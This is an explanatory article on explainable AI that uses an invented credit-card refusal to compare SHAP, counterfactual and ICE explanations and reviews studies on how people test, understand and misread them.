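# Explainable AI that does not adapt to its audience: effects on comprehension and confidence, and methods of tailoring

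## What an explanation of AI advice is, and who it is for

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that looks for ways to give people the reasons behind an artificial intelligence system's outputs. Typical outputs are advice that a person has to decide how to act on, such as a credit score, a suggested diagnosis or a fraud warning. An explanation is any account the system gives of why it produced an output or how it works. The user is whoever receives that account, whether the engineer who built the system, the professional who works with it, or the person whose loan or treatment depends on it.

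Modern AI systems need explanations because developers train them on examples instead of writing their rules by hand. To build a model that scores loan applications, for instance, developers collect past applications with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit those outcomes well. The parameters need not correspond to reasons that a person would recognise. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, linked the opacity of such networks to their hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and today's largest models are far bigger.

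A bank could print every weight in its model, but the printout would help almost no one. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability in Context* that having the formula does not make a decision understandable. They add that even linear regressions and decision trees, the textbook examples of readable models, become hard to follow with enough inputs. A language model will give reasons for its answer if a user asks, but those reasons are another output, and they are not guaranteed to match the calculation that produced the answer.

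If an AI system gives only a score, the user can only accept or reject it. An explanation gives the user something to check. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) lists four uses for explanations in medical programs: they help builders find errors in a program's reasoning, assure users that the reasoning is logical, persuade them that surprising advice is right, and teach them what they do not know. These aims can conflict, because an explanation that persuades well may also persuade users when the advice is wrong.

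### One refusal, three explanations

Nora, an invented applicant, asks her bank for a higher credit card limit. Her case is based on an experiment. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) trained a three-layer neural network on a standard set of home-credit records and recast the task as a card-limit decision. The model takes six inputs and returns a score from 0 to 100, and the bank approves at 50 or above. Nora scores 38, so the bank turns her down. All the figures in her case are fictitious.

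| Input | Nora's value | Contribution to her score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit used | 82% | −11 |
| On-time payment rate | 88% | −6 |
| Months since last credit application | 2 | −4 |
| Loans not paid off | 60% | −2 |
| Months since last late payment | 20 | +3 |
| Number of loans | 5 | +3 |

The right-hand column is a **feature importance** explanation, which scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. SHAP, a common method, starts from the model's average score (55 here) and reveals Nora's inputs one at a time, measuring how far the expected score moves at each step. It then averages each input's movements over all 720 possible orders of the six inputs. The contributions therefore add up exactly to the 17-point difference between 55 and 38. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near the case being explained and takes the scores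 from the simple model.

A **counterfactual explanation** states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, usually the smallest one. Nora's might read, "If you had used 55% of your available credit and your last application had been seven months ago, you would have scored 51 and received the higher limit." Which change is smallest depends on how the method measures distance, because there is no natural way to compare a percentage point of credit with a month of waiting.

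**Individual conditional expectation** (ICE), introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), shows how a model's score for one person changes as one input varies across its whole range. For Nora, the curve plots f(x, c) against x, where f is the model, x is the input under study and c is her other five inputs, held at their actual values. Her score is 38 at her current level of credit used, and the curve rises to 46 at 55% and 50 at 30%.

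These explanations describe the same refusal by the same model and do not contradict each other, but they differ in scope. Xuan and colleagues listed four things an applicant might want to know and marked which of them each type of explanation can support.

| What the applicant wants to know | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which inputs mattered most to this score? | Yes | No | No |
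| Did my present value raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the score rise or fall if this input went up? | No | No | Yes |
| What could I change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Nora's number of loans is an example of why the columns differ. It added 3 to her score because five loans compares well with the average. But if her ICE curve for that input peaks at five, a sixth loan would lower her score, which the +3 does not show. If she reads the +3 as a reason to borrow again, she makes an out-of-scope inference, which is a conclusion that the explanation cannot support.

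The last "Yes" in the ICE column needs a qualification. Nora can find an action on a single curve if that curve crosses 50, but adding the gains from two curves is safe only when the two inputs do not interact. Using 55% of her credit gains her 8 points, and applying seven months after her last application gains her, say, 3. Adding these gains gives a score of 49, which would mean another refusal, but the model gives 51 when both inputs change together. Goldstein and colleagues state the condition as f(x, c) = g(x) + h(c). In a model of this form, every applicant's curve for x has the same shape and only the height differs. A neural network need not have that form.

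### What the applicant, the loan officer and the developer need

All of Nora's explanations are local, meaning that each explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the whole model behaves. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, uses both kinds to examine what different people would want from a bank's loan model.

The applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what would reverse it. For Nora, that means a counterfactual explanation or something close to one.

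The loan officer, by contrast, has to decide whether the model's recommendation is sound. The network in the 2026 experiment was 73% accurate, so roughly one prediction in four was wrong. Acting on the advice is called reliance, and it is appropriate when the officer accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Telling the officer that Nora should use less credit does little to help them judge the advice. Arya and colleagues propose showing similar past applicants and their outcomes, using an algorithm that picks out a few representative cases and weights them. If earlier officers left written reasons for their decisions, a bank could also train a model to give its reasons in the same language.

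A developer wants to find out where the model is weak, and a single refusal shows little of that. It would help more to know the regions where the model is less confident, or to have a set of rules that approximates its behaviour over thousands of applicants. The thesis *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) divides a credit-approval case in much the same way, with rules for the data scientist, prototypical customers for the loan officer, and, for the customer, the factors that could change the decision.

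Roles and explanations match less closely than such lists suggest. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, assigns the explanation "your profile resembles that of another person we refused" to the AI scientist, whereas the IBM paper gives similar cases to the loan officer. In both works, the explanation is meant for someone who has to validate the model, so the task seems to matter more than the job title. Both also say that hearing about another refused applicant does little to help the person who was denied a loan.

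A single summary in simpler wording would not serve all three of the bank's users, because they need different calculations. Nora's counterfactual comes from searching around her own profile, the officer's comparison needs other customers' records, and the developer's rules need the whole population. An average can also be wrong for nearly everyone it covers. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose steeply with one input in about half the cases and fell just as steeply in the rest, depending on a third variable. The average of the fitted curves was almost flat. An executive reading that average would conclude that the input hardly mattered, even though it mattered a great deal for each applicant.

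Tailoring means changing the content, level or form of an explanation to suit a particular user or group. A system bases these changes on a user model, which is its stored or inferred estimate of what a user knows, believes and wants to know.

### Faithful, comprehended, trusted, useful

People often call an explanation "good" without saying which of four properties they mean. An explanation can have any of these properties without the others.

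An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the system actually computed, and *comprehended* if a test shows that the user can draw correct inferences from it. Asking Nora whether she followed it measures only her perceived understanding, which may differ from her comprehension. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) makes the same distinction in its principles for explainable AI, listing "explanation accuracy" separately from "meaningful", its word for explanations that individual users can understand. The printout of every weight is faithful, but Nora would comprehend none of it. If a letter attributed the refusal to her age, she would easily comprehend it, but it would be false because age is not among the six inputs.

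Trust in advice is the user's confidence that the advice is right, as distinct from confidence in her own judgement. She *trusts* an explanation when she takes it as grounds for that confidence, which she can do for bad reasons. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) observe in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that people can place high trust in unfaithful explanations however well they understand them, and that an easily understood explanation does not guarantee trust. They cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated explanations to hide a model's unfairness, then tested whether users would believe the model was fair. Higher trust is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has served its purpose.

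A *useful* explanation helps the user do what she needs to do. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) gives the example of Judith, who wants $5,600 to start a business but is refused a loan because her credit rating is F. In one version, the lender tells her that a rating of C would have secured the loan. In another, the lender tells her that she could reach a C in six months by setting up automatic deductions from her savings, so that her card payments arrive on time. She would probably understand both equally well, but only the second tells her what steps to take. It also includes a forecast about ratings and savings accounts that goes beyond the loan decision itself. Someone has to check that forecast separately, or the lender has made the explanation more useful by making it less faithful.

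### MYCIN and the missing reason

The history of the field suggests that neural networks are not the only cause of these problems. MYCIN, a medical advice program of the 1970s, recommended treatment for serious infections using several hundred readable if-then rules that its builders had acquired from experts. One rule was, roughly, that if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that it is *Neisseria*.

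A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY when the program asked for a fact, or HOW to see how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would display the rules involved. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues justified this design by arguing that printing the rules in English is explanation enough if they adequately show why the program took an action. The design therefore depends on the rules meeting that condition.

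Wallis and Shortliffe showed where it fails. In their example, a user asks whether MYCIN uses the antibiotic carbenicillin to treat a bloodstream infection caused by *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a dangerous bacterium. The program answers yes and ranks the options. The first choices are carbenicillin combined with tobramycin, gentamicin or amikacin, and the second choices are the last three drugs on their own. The list is correct, but the rule behind it omits synergism, which means that the two drugs in a pair work better together against this infection than their separate effects would suggest.

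A specialist in infectious diseases supplies that fact from memory and probably never notices that it was missing. A student cannot tell why there are two drugs when one might do. The student might suppose that the second drug is a precaution in case the first fails, and drop it for a patient who tolerates it badly. MYCIN's builders had written the rules largely for efficiency, so they left out steps that every expert knew. The explanation was about as faithful as an explanation can be, but whether it worked depended on the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe responded with a prototype that adjusted its explanations to the user's level of expertise.

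### "Given an audience"

The definition of explainable AI eventually came to reflect this dependence on the reader. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues proposed the most quoted version in 2019. It opens with the words "Given an audience" and calls an AI system explainable if it gives details or reasons that make its workings clear to that audience or easy for them to follow. Bello and colleagues, who include Francisco Herrera, an author of the 2019 paper, quote it in 2025.

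The 2019 paper starts from a definition that David Gunning wrote for a US defence research programme, which describes techniques that let people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. The paper considers this incomplete because it omits other purposes, such as fairness and causality. It then adapts the Cambridge Dictionary's entry for "explanation", replacing the person explaining with a model. Because both which details count as reasons and whether they make anything clear depend on the audience, the paper adds the audience to the definition.

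By contrast, *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability by how far one can explain a model's output to "a human", without specifying which human. Under that wording, MYCIN's drug list counts as explainable if one specialist follows it. Under the 2019 wording, it is explainable to specialists but not to students, which better describes what happened.

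The 2019 definition has its own weakness: it requires only that the system's functioning become clear or easy to understand, and a false but simple story can seem very clear. Elsewhere in the same paper, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe an explanation as both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision maker, but their definition omits the accuracy condition. They also concede that it is hard to measure objectively whether someone has understood.

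## How to test whether a user has understood

Researchers test comprehension with five main kinds of task, and a user can do well on one and badly on another. All five can be applied to the example of Nora's refused card limit.

### Predicting a new case

In forward simulation, a user studies some cases with their explanations and then predicts the model's output for a new one. Nora's loan officer might look through 16 explained applications and then be asked, "Omar has used 35% of his credit, makes 97% of his payments on time and has three loans. Will the model approve him?" (A real question would list all six inputs.) The officer's answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong about Omar.

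Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identified several ways to spoil such a test. If the officer sees the explanation of the case he has to predict, he may only need to add Nora's contributions to the average of 55 to get 38, even if he understands nothing about the model. He can also score well by knowing about borrowers, since an officer who always knew the true outcome would match the bank's network 73% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on cases they had not seen explained. Half were cases the model had got right and half were cases it had got wrong, so knowing the true outcome earned only 50%. They also measured how well each person predicted before seeing any explanations.

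Even a well-built test does not show why someone predicts correctly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wiggly curves with one region highlighted. A simulated AI labelled a curve "A" if that region held a peak and "B" if it held a valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the label for 20 more. The 51 people who saw fully correct highlights averaged 69%, where guessing gives 50%, and 23 of them got at least 16 right. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else and two found no pattern.

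### Predicting the effect of a change

In counterfactual simulation, the user sees a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that case. One question might be: "Nora cuts her credit used from 82% to 55% and nothing else changes. Would the bank approve her?" The answer is no, because she would score 46. Someone who had skimmed her counterfactual explanation might say yes because it mentions 55%, but the explanation combines that figure with a longer wait since her last application.

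For Nora, this question is close to the decision she faces. But it covers only cases similar to hers, and the result depends on which changes the tester picks. Most people would guess that using less credit helps, so asking only whether her score would rise or fall mainly tests common sense.

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of prediction test with 32 undergraduates, using film reviews and income records. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy by about 9.5 percentage points in the counterfactual test but made no clear difference in the forward test. Across both tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 points. Most other results were inconclusive. The margins of error were around nine points either way, so the study could easily have missed modest benefits.

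### Reading the explanation and knowing its limits

A simpler test is to ask users about something the explanation states, such as which input lowered Nora's score the most. The answer is "credit used", at −11. Such questions are easy to write and mark, and a user who fails them will probably struggle with harder ones. But Nora could answer correctly by finding the most negative number in the table, without knowing what the numbers measure.

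For other questions, the right answer is "cannot tell". Suppose Nora has seen only the feature importance table, and the tester asks, "Would a sixth loan raise her score?" She cannot tell, because the +3 describes only her current five loans. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues used both kinds of question. For each of four types of explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and one that it left open, and rated their confidence in each judgement. Participants found the open statements harder.

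A test must include questions that the explanation answers as well as questions it leaves open, because a user who replies "cannot tell" to everything would get full marks on the open ones. The correct reply also depends on what the user has seen. For example, Nora could answer the question about a sixth loan if she had seen an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for the number of loans.

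### Explaining it back

The tester can also ask Nora to explain in her own words how the model produced her score. Her answer may reveal a misconception that nobody thought to put in a multiple-choice question. Prediction scores alone would not have shown that 23 of the 200 participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues described only the coloured highlights and did not mention the curve underneath.

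Marking such answers is difficult. Two people marked all 200 using the same guidelines and at first disagreed on 27, even though the researchers had invented the AI's rule and could state it in a sentence. Nobody can state so briefly how Nora's network works, so a marker would have to compare her account with other explanations, which also simplify the model.

A user's explanation can understate or overstate what they understand. In the group whose highlights overlapped the correct region by 85%, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them predicted at least 16 curves correctly. A brief mention of "peaks" could earn credit for naming the rule.

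### Why self-report is a poor substitute

Asking users whether they understood is much easier than testing them, but it is less reliable because people overrate their understanding of complicated things, such as bicycles and tides. They lower their estimate when they have to explain how those things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

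In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in users of SHAP. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform. They saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet, with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each input had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could also call up more requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

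Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part online without one. At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 (they could name the model's inputs) to 7 (they knew how much individual values mattered and how those values interacted).

| Stage | Average rating, moderated (40) | Average rating, online (107) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
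| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test questions, participants had to choose which of five bands a borrower's predicted risk fell into. In the other two, they had to choose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Many wrong answers were close, with answers a little over one band off on average.

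Writing an explanation was enough to lower the moderated group's ratings, but the online group spent less time on it and hardly changed theirs. Answering the test questions lowered neither group's average. Online participants mostly found out how little they had understood when they saw their results, and 67% of them then lowered their ratings by at least one point. Their final average rating was lower than their average before they saw any explanation.

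Some of that last drop may be disappointment at a bad mark. The study also had no group that took the test without explanations, so it cannot show how much SHAP helped. It does show that users' first ratings were a poor guide to how they would do on the test.

Baer and colleagues found much the same with a different task. The correlation between any self-rating and prediction accuracy, averaged across their four groups, was at most 0.24. In the group with the least accurate highlights, people predicted at about chance level, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Ratings correlated with accuracy somewhat better when the highlights were fully correct, but real users usually cannot tell whether they are.

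Researchers still rely on users' own reports of how well they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text written by a language model to visual explanations such as charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The online participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues also reported a gain in understanding, but they then got two thirds of their answers wrong.

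### Predicting the AI versus deciding with it

Even a good prediction test may measure the wrong thing. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's advice, and predicting the model's output is a proxy task, an easier-to-study stand-in for that decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from such a task carry over to actual decisions.

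Researchers showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained itself either with four similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

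| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Format that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

Showing similar meals and listing ingredients worked equally well in the prediction task. When people made their own decisions, similar meals helped them catch the AI's errors, but most people preferred and trusted the ingredient list. A designer who looked only at the prediction scores would have missed this difference, and would have picked the worse format by asking the decision-makers which they preferred. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

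They think this is because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention. Eleven people are too few to settle that, but the result is a reason to be careful with think-aloud tests.

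### Language models as test subjects

Tests with people are slow and often small. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, relied on 28 student volunteers. Some researchers now give the questions to language models instead. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an early case, judged the simulated users by how often they agreed with human ones. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) reran one human study with seven models. The best two reproduced six of the study's nine statistical outcomes. All seven did best at predicting outputs and worst at imitating people's confidence.

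The broadest comparison so far, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), adapted five human studies for 14 models and checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The models averaged 0.65, with scores from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude 4.8 Opus, for example, averaged 0.61 and got one study's order largely backwards.

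That 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three items have six possible orders, and half of those give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so a random order would often seem to agree with people. In a fourth study, on advice to rejected loan applicants, the figure measures how far the models' willingness to act fell as the required changes grew, not how closely their rankings matched people's. The human participants had also shown that trend.

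Kenny and colleagues also work out when a simulated ranking can be trusted. Let μ be people's average result with an explanation and ε the language model's error in estimating it. The model is sure to rank explanations i and j correctly if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

A model that overestimates people's scores on two types of explanation by ten points each still ranks the two correctly. But in one of the human studies, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones, so errors that differed by just over two points could reverse the ranking. Research on tailoring often compares versions of the same explanation, and the gaps between them may well be this small.

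A simulated user may also predict correctly without needing the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. Always giving the true answer, whatever the classifier's output, would have scored 50%. With no explanations or examples, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, and explanations added little. A language model asked about Nora could likewise guess that heavy credit use leads to refusal.

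When the class names were hidden behind labels such as "Class_0", the top-scoring "explanation" merely revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon". Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that the classifier got wrong, using unfamiliar tasks, and checking for such leaks. They tested only fairly small models as simulators, without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently.

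A test can also give the opposite result when the simulated reader is stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five simulated readers to test explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong.

*ConSim* (2025), which introduced the method that Poché and colleagues examined, presents simulated users as a way to decide which human studies are worth running. Kenny and colleagues recommend much the same. They add that sampling one model many times does not reproduce the differences in expertise and attention among real people, and those differences are the reason for tailoring explanations.

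## How accurate explanations are misread

Suppose Nora correctly reads in her feature importance table that her credit use, her on-time payment rate and the short time since her last application all lowered her score. The table does not show what she should do next, so she assumes that these inputs counted against her because they were too low and that she should raise them. Paying on time more often and waiting longer before applying would probably help, but using more of her credit would lower her score further.

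Nora read every number correctly and still reached a false belief. SHAP produced the numbers by comparing her with the average applicant, but the table does not say so. She wanted to know what would happen if an input changed, which the numbers do not show, so she assumed that a negative number meant the input was too low. Someone who knew how SHAP works could see that this assumption is unsafe, but Nora has no reason to doubt it.

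Xuan and colleagues saw people reason this way in interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, and called the explanations "leaky". An explanation is leaky when it leaves out details that users need to tell whether their conclusion follows. The term comes from software, where a "leaky abstraction" is a simplified view of a system that works until a hidden detail starts to matter. For example, a program can treat a file on a distant server like a file on its own disk until the connection drops. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question, so Nora's table works well if she only asks which input lowered her score the most.

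### Three misreadings of one refusal

Nora's first mistake is close to one that an interviewee made. Three inputs had negative contributions, the interviewee said, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". A little algebra shows why this fails. Suppose the inputs are independent of one another and their effects simply add up, so that the score is f(x, c) = g(x) + h(c), where x is one input and c is all the others. The SHAP contribution of x is then

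g(x) − (the average of g over all applicants).

The contribution shows whether Nora's value adds more or less to her score than other people's values add to theirs, but the effect of raising x a little depends on the slope of g at her present value. Both rows of the table have a minus sign, yet Nora should change the two inputs in opposite directions. For credit used, g falls as x rises and she is far above average, so she should lower the input. For on-time payments, g rises with x and she is below average, so she should raise it.

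Another misreading is to mistake one person's ranking for the model's general rule. Nora might tell Omar, who uses 35% of his credit, that the bank's model relies on credit use above all. If 35% is about average, credit use contributes almost nothing to Omar's score, and some other input tops his list. A global ranking usually averages the size of each input's contribution over many applicants, so it may not match Nora's list or Omar's. One interviewee who saw a global ranking after a local one couldn't tell why they differed and called it "very confusing".

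The last misreading concerns ICE curves. An interviewee concluded that on-time payments had mattered most to the score because they had "the steepest curve". Suppose Nora's curve for on-time payments climbs by one point per percentage point around her present 88%. Her curve for credit used drops 12 points between 30% and 82%, which is about 0.23 points per percentage point. Judged by steepness, on-time payments matter four times as much, yet they cost her 6 points and credit use cost her 11. The reason is how far she is from the average applicant on each input. If the averages are 94% and 35%, the rough sums are:

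- on-time payments: 1 × 6 percentage points below average = 6 points lost
- credit used: 0.23 × 47 percentage points above average ≈ 11 points lost

Steepness also depends on the units. If the bank measured the time since her last application in years instead of months, that curve would be 12 times as steep, although the model would be the same.

### What nine people assumed

The nine interviewees had no training in machine learning, but all had applied for a credit card. They studied the case of Alex, a refused applicant with a score of 31, using one explanation at a time, either feature importance, a counterfactual explanation or ICE curves. With each explanation, they tried to answer the four questions, which ranged from which inputs mattered most to how Alex could reach 50, and described how they got each answer. No single explanation can answer all four.

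The interviewees mostly understood what each explanation showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed and instead worked one out from an assumption.

| Explanation | What they tried to work out | What they assumed | People (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature importance | The effect of raising an input | A contribution's sign and size show what a change would do | 4 |
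| Feature importance | How to reach 50 | The signs show which way to move each input | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which inputs mattered most | Inputs in the smallest change matter most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a present value helped or hurt | An input that has to rise must have lowered the score | 4 |
| ICE | Which inputs mattered most | The steepness or shape of a curve shows importance | 9 |
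| ICE | Whether a present value helped or hurt | The curve's position at that value shows its contribution | 6 |
| ICE | How the model treats other applicants | One person's curves hold for everyone | 9 |

These assumptions are reasonable, and some of them are often right. Nora's counterfactual combines lower credit use with a longer wait between applications, and both inputs did lower her score. But if she reads it as a list of what mattered most, she will overlook her record of on-time payments, which lowered her score more than the recent application did. The search for a counterfactual only has to find a small change that raises the score to 50, which it can do without changing an important input.

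The interview questions may have encouraged guessing, because "Which three features had the biggest impact" implies that there is an answer. However, the same researchers found the same habit in a later online experiment with 316 people, who could answer "cannot tell". All nine interviewees assumed that the gains from several ICE curves can be added together. The researchers counted this as correct, although it is safe only when the inputs do not interact.

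### More explanations on the screen

To see whether supplying missing information would help, Xuan and colleagues showed the interviewees all three explanations side by side in a dashboard. Together, the explanations could answer all four questions, but the interviewees did not reliably correct their mistakes. They tended to choose the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything.

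One interviewee had ranked the inputs from the ICE curves. The feature importance chart seemed to match this ranking, which the interviewee took as proof that the curves show importance. Another said of the increases and decreases in that chart that "it doesn't make sense to me what [they] are for", and continued to use only ICE.

A third concluded that the number of loans had helped Alex, because Alex's value was at the peak of its curve and the counterfactual did not include more loans. The first reason would be sound if the inputs did not interact, since the value that adds the most points cannot add fewer than the average. It can fail in a neural network, because Alex's curve is drawn with the other inputs fixed at Alex's values, while SHAP also averages over other people's values. The second reason is no evidence, because an input can be missing from the smallest change whether it helped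 or hurt.

The interviewees had already given and defended their answers before they saw the dashboard. People who see all three explanations from the start might do better, but the study did not test that.

### The easiest explanations to follow

Nine interviews can show how a misreading arises, but they are too few to show how common it is. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, the earlier experiment by Xuan and colleagues, reports figures from 200 online participants in the UK. The researchers chose two models simple enough to explain exactly, so that any mistakes would come from the reader. They used a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, and a decision tree, which follows a series of yes-or-no questions. Both models classified people as being at high or low risk of a chronic disease, using measurements such as glucose and body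 mass index (BMI).

Each participant saw four explanations of one of the models:

- a bar chart of global feature importance
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two inputs vary and the rest stay fixed
- a counterfactual sentence
- the whole model, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with its weights

Each explanation came with a new patient and a different disease, so that participants could not carry over what they had learned. In one counterfactual, the patient would have been low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Participants then answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to statements such as that a BMI of 29 alone would have been enough (false) and that BMI and glucose were the most influential inputs (cannot infer).

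| Explanation | Correct on the statement it supported | Correct on the statement it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are derived from the regression coefficients in the paper. Random guessing would score 33% in either column. Participants scored lower than that on three of the four open statements because they avoided the correct answer, "cannot infer". On average, they chose it fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times.

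Xuan and colleagues conclude that people most readily misread the explanations they find easiest to follow. Participants rated the decision surface and the feature importance chart as the easiest to understand, and they recognised the limits of both less often than those of the counterfactual. The whole model was the hardest to follow, yet participants were not significantly better at spotting its limits than those of the two easy explanations. The evidence for this conclusion therefore comes mainly from the counterfactual.

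Differences between the statements may also explain part of the result. In the decision-tree version, the open statement for feature importance was that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Agreeing with it looks like Nora's error of reading importance as direction, but many people would agree from general knowledge without looking at the chart. The decision surface and the counterfactual are easier to compare, because in that version both had the same open statement.

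On the supported statements, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. On the open statements the pattern reversed, and those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they could not tell. This reversal was statistically significant for feature importance and the whole model, but not for the other two. Participants who did better on the supported statements were not clearly better on the open ones.

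### Data scientists and their own tools

Most of those participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. A background in science or technology improved scores on the supported statements but made no clear difference on the open ones. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested data scientists, who had much more relevant expertise and were using the kind of explanation tools made for them.

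Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a model that predicted, from 1994 US census data, whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each used either the standard SHAP software or a tool that fits a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input, so a user can see the whole model by looking at the curves. The researchers had built in six problems that practitioners often meet. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The model therefore learned to associate being 38 with a high income, and its age graph had a spike there.

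The graph described the model accurately, but the spike came from a fault in the data. Only four of the eleven participants questioned it. One of the others remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. This is also an out-of-scope inference, because the participant took a fact about the model as a fact about the world. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence in their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

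Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, all of whom had access to a tutorial, and asked what the axes of the graphs represented. For the graphs that explain a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately, 16.4% were partly accurate, and about 55% misunderstood it. Many of those who misunderstood the graphs took the score for the model's prediction or the true answer. Some of the eleven data scientists in the first study had made up for what they didn't understand by trusting the people who made the tool. One who had not fully grasped SHAP values said, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason".

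In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But some experienced people still relied on intuition and only glanced at the graphs. GAM users read their graphs more accurately than SHAP users.

Survey respondents' confidence in understanding the graphs correlated at 0.49 with their accuracy in reading them, which seems to contradict the idea that users are simply overconfident. However, the accuracy questions were about what the graphs displayed, such as which input ranked third. The result therefore fits the pattern in the 200-person experiment. People's confidence is some guide to whether they have read an explanation correctly, but it is a poor indicator of whether they have inferred more than the explanation shows.

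### Biased users or incomplete explanations

Researchers disagree about why users misread accurate explanations. If users' biases are to blame, designers should train users or slow them down, but if the explanations leave out too much, designers should add what is missing.

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) lists mental shortcuts that can lead users to misread a faithful explanation. People find longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones, form opinions from the first thing they see, and treat examples that come easily to mind as typical. The interviewee who took the agreement between two charts as proof probably showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

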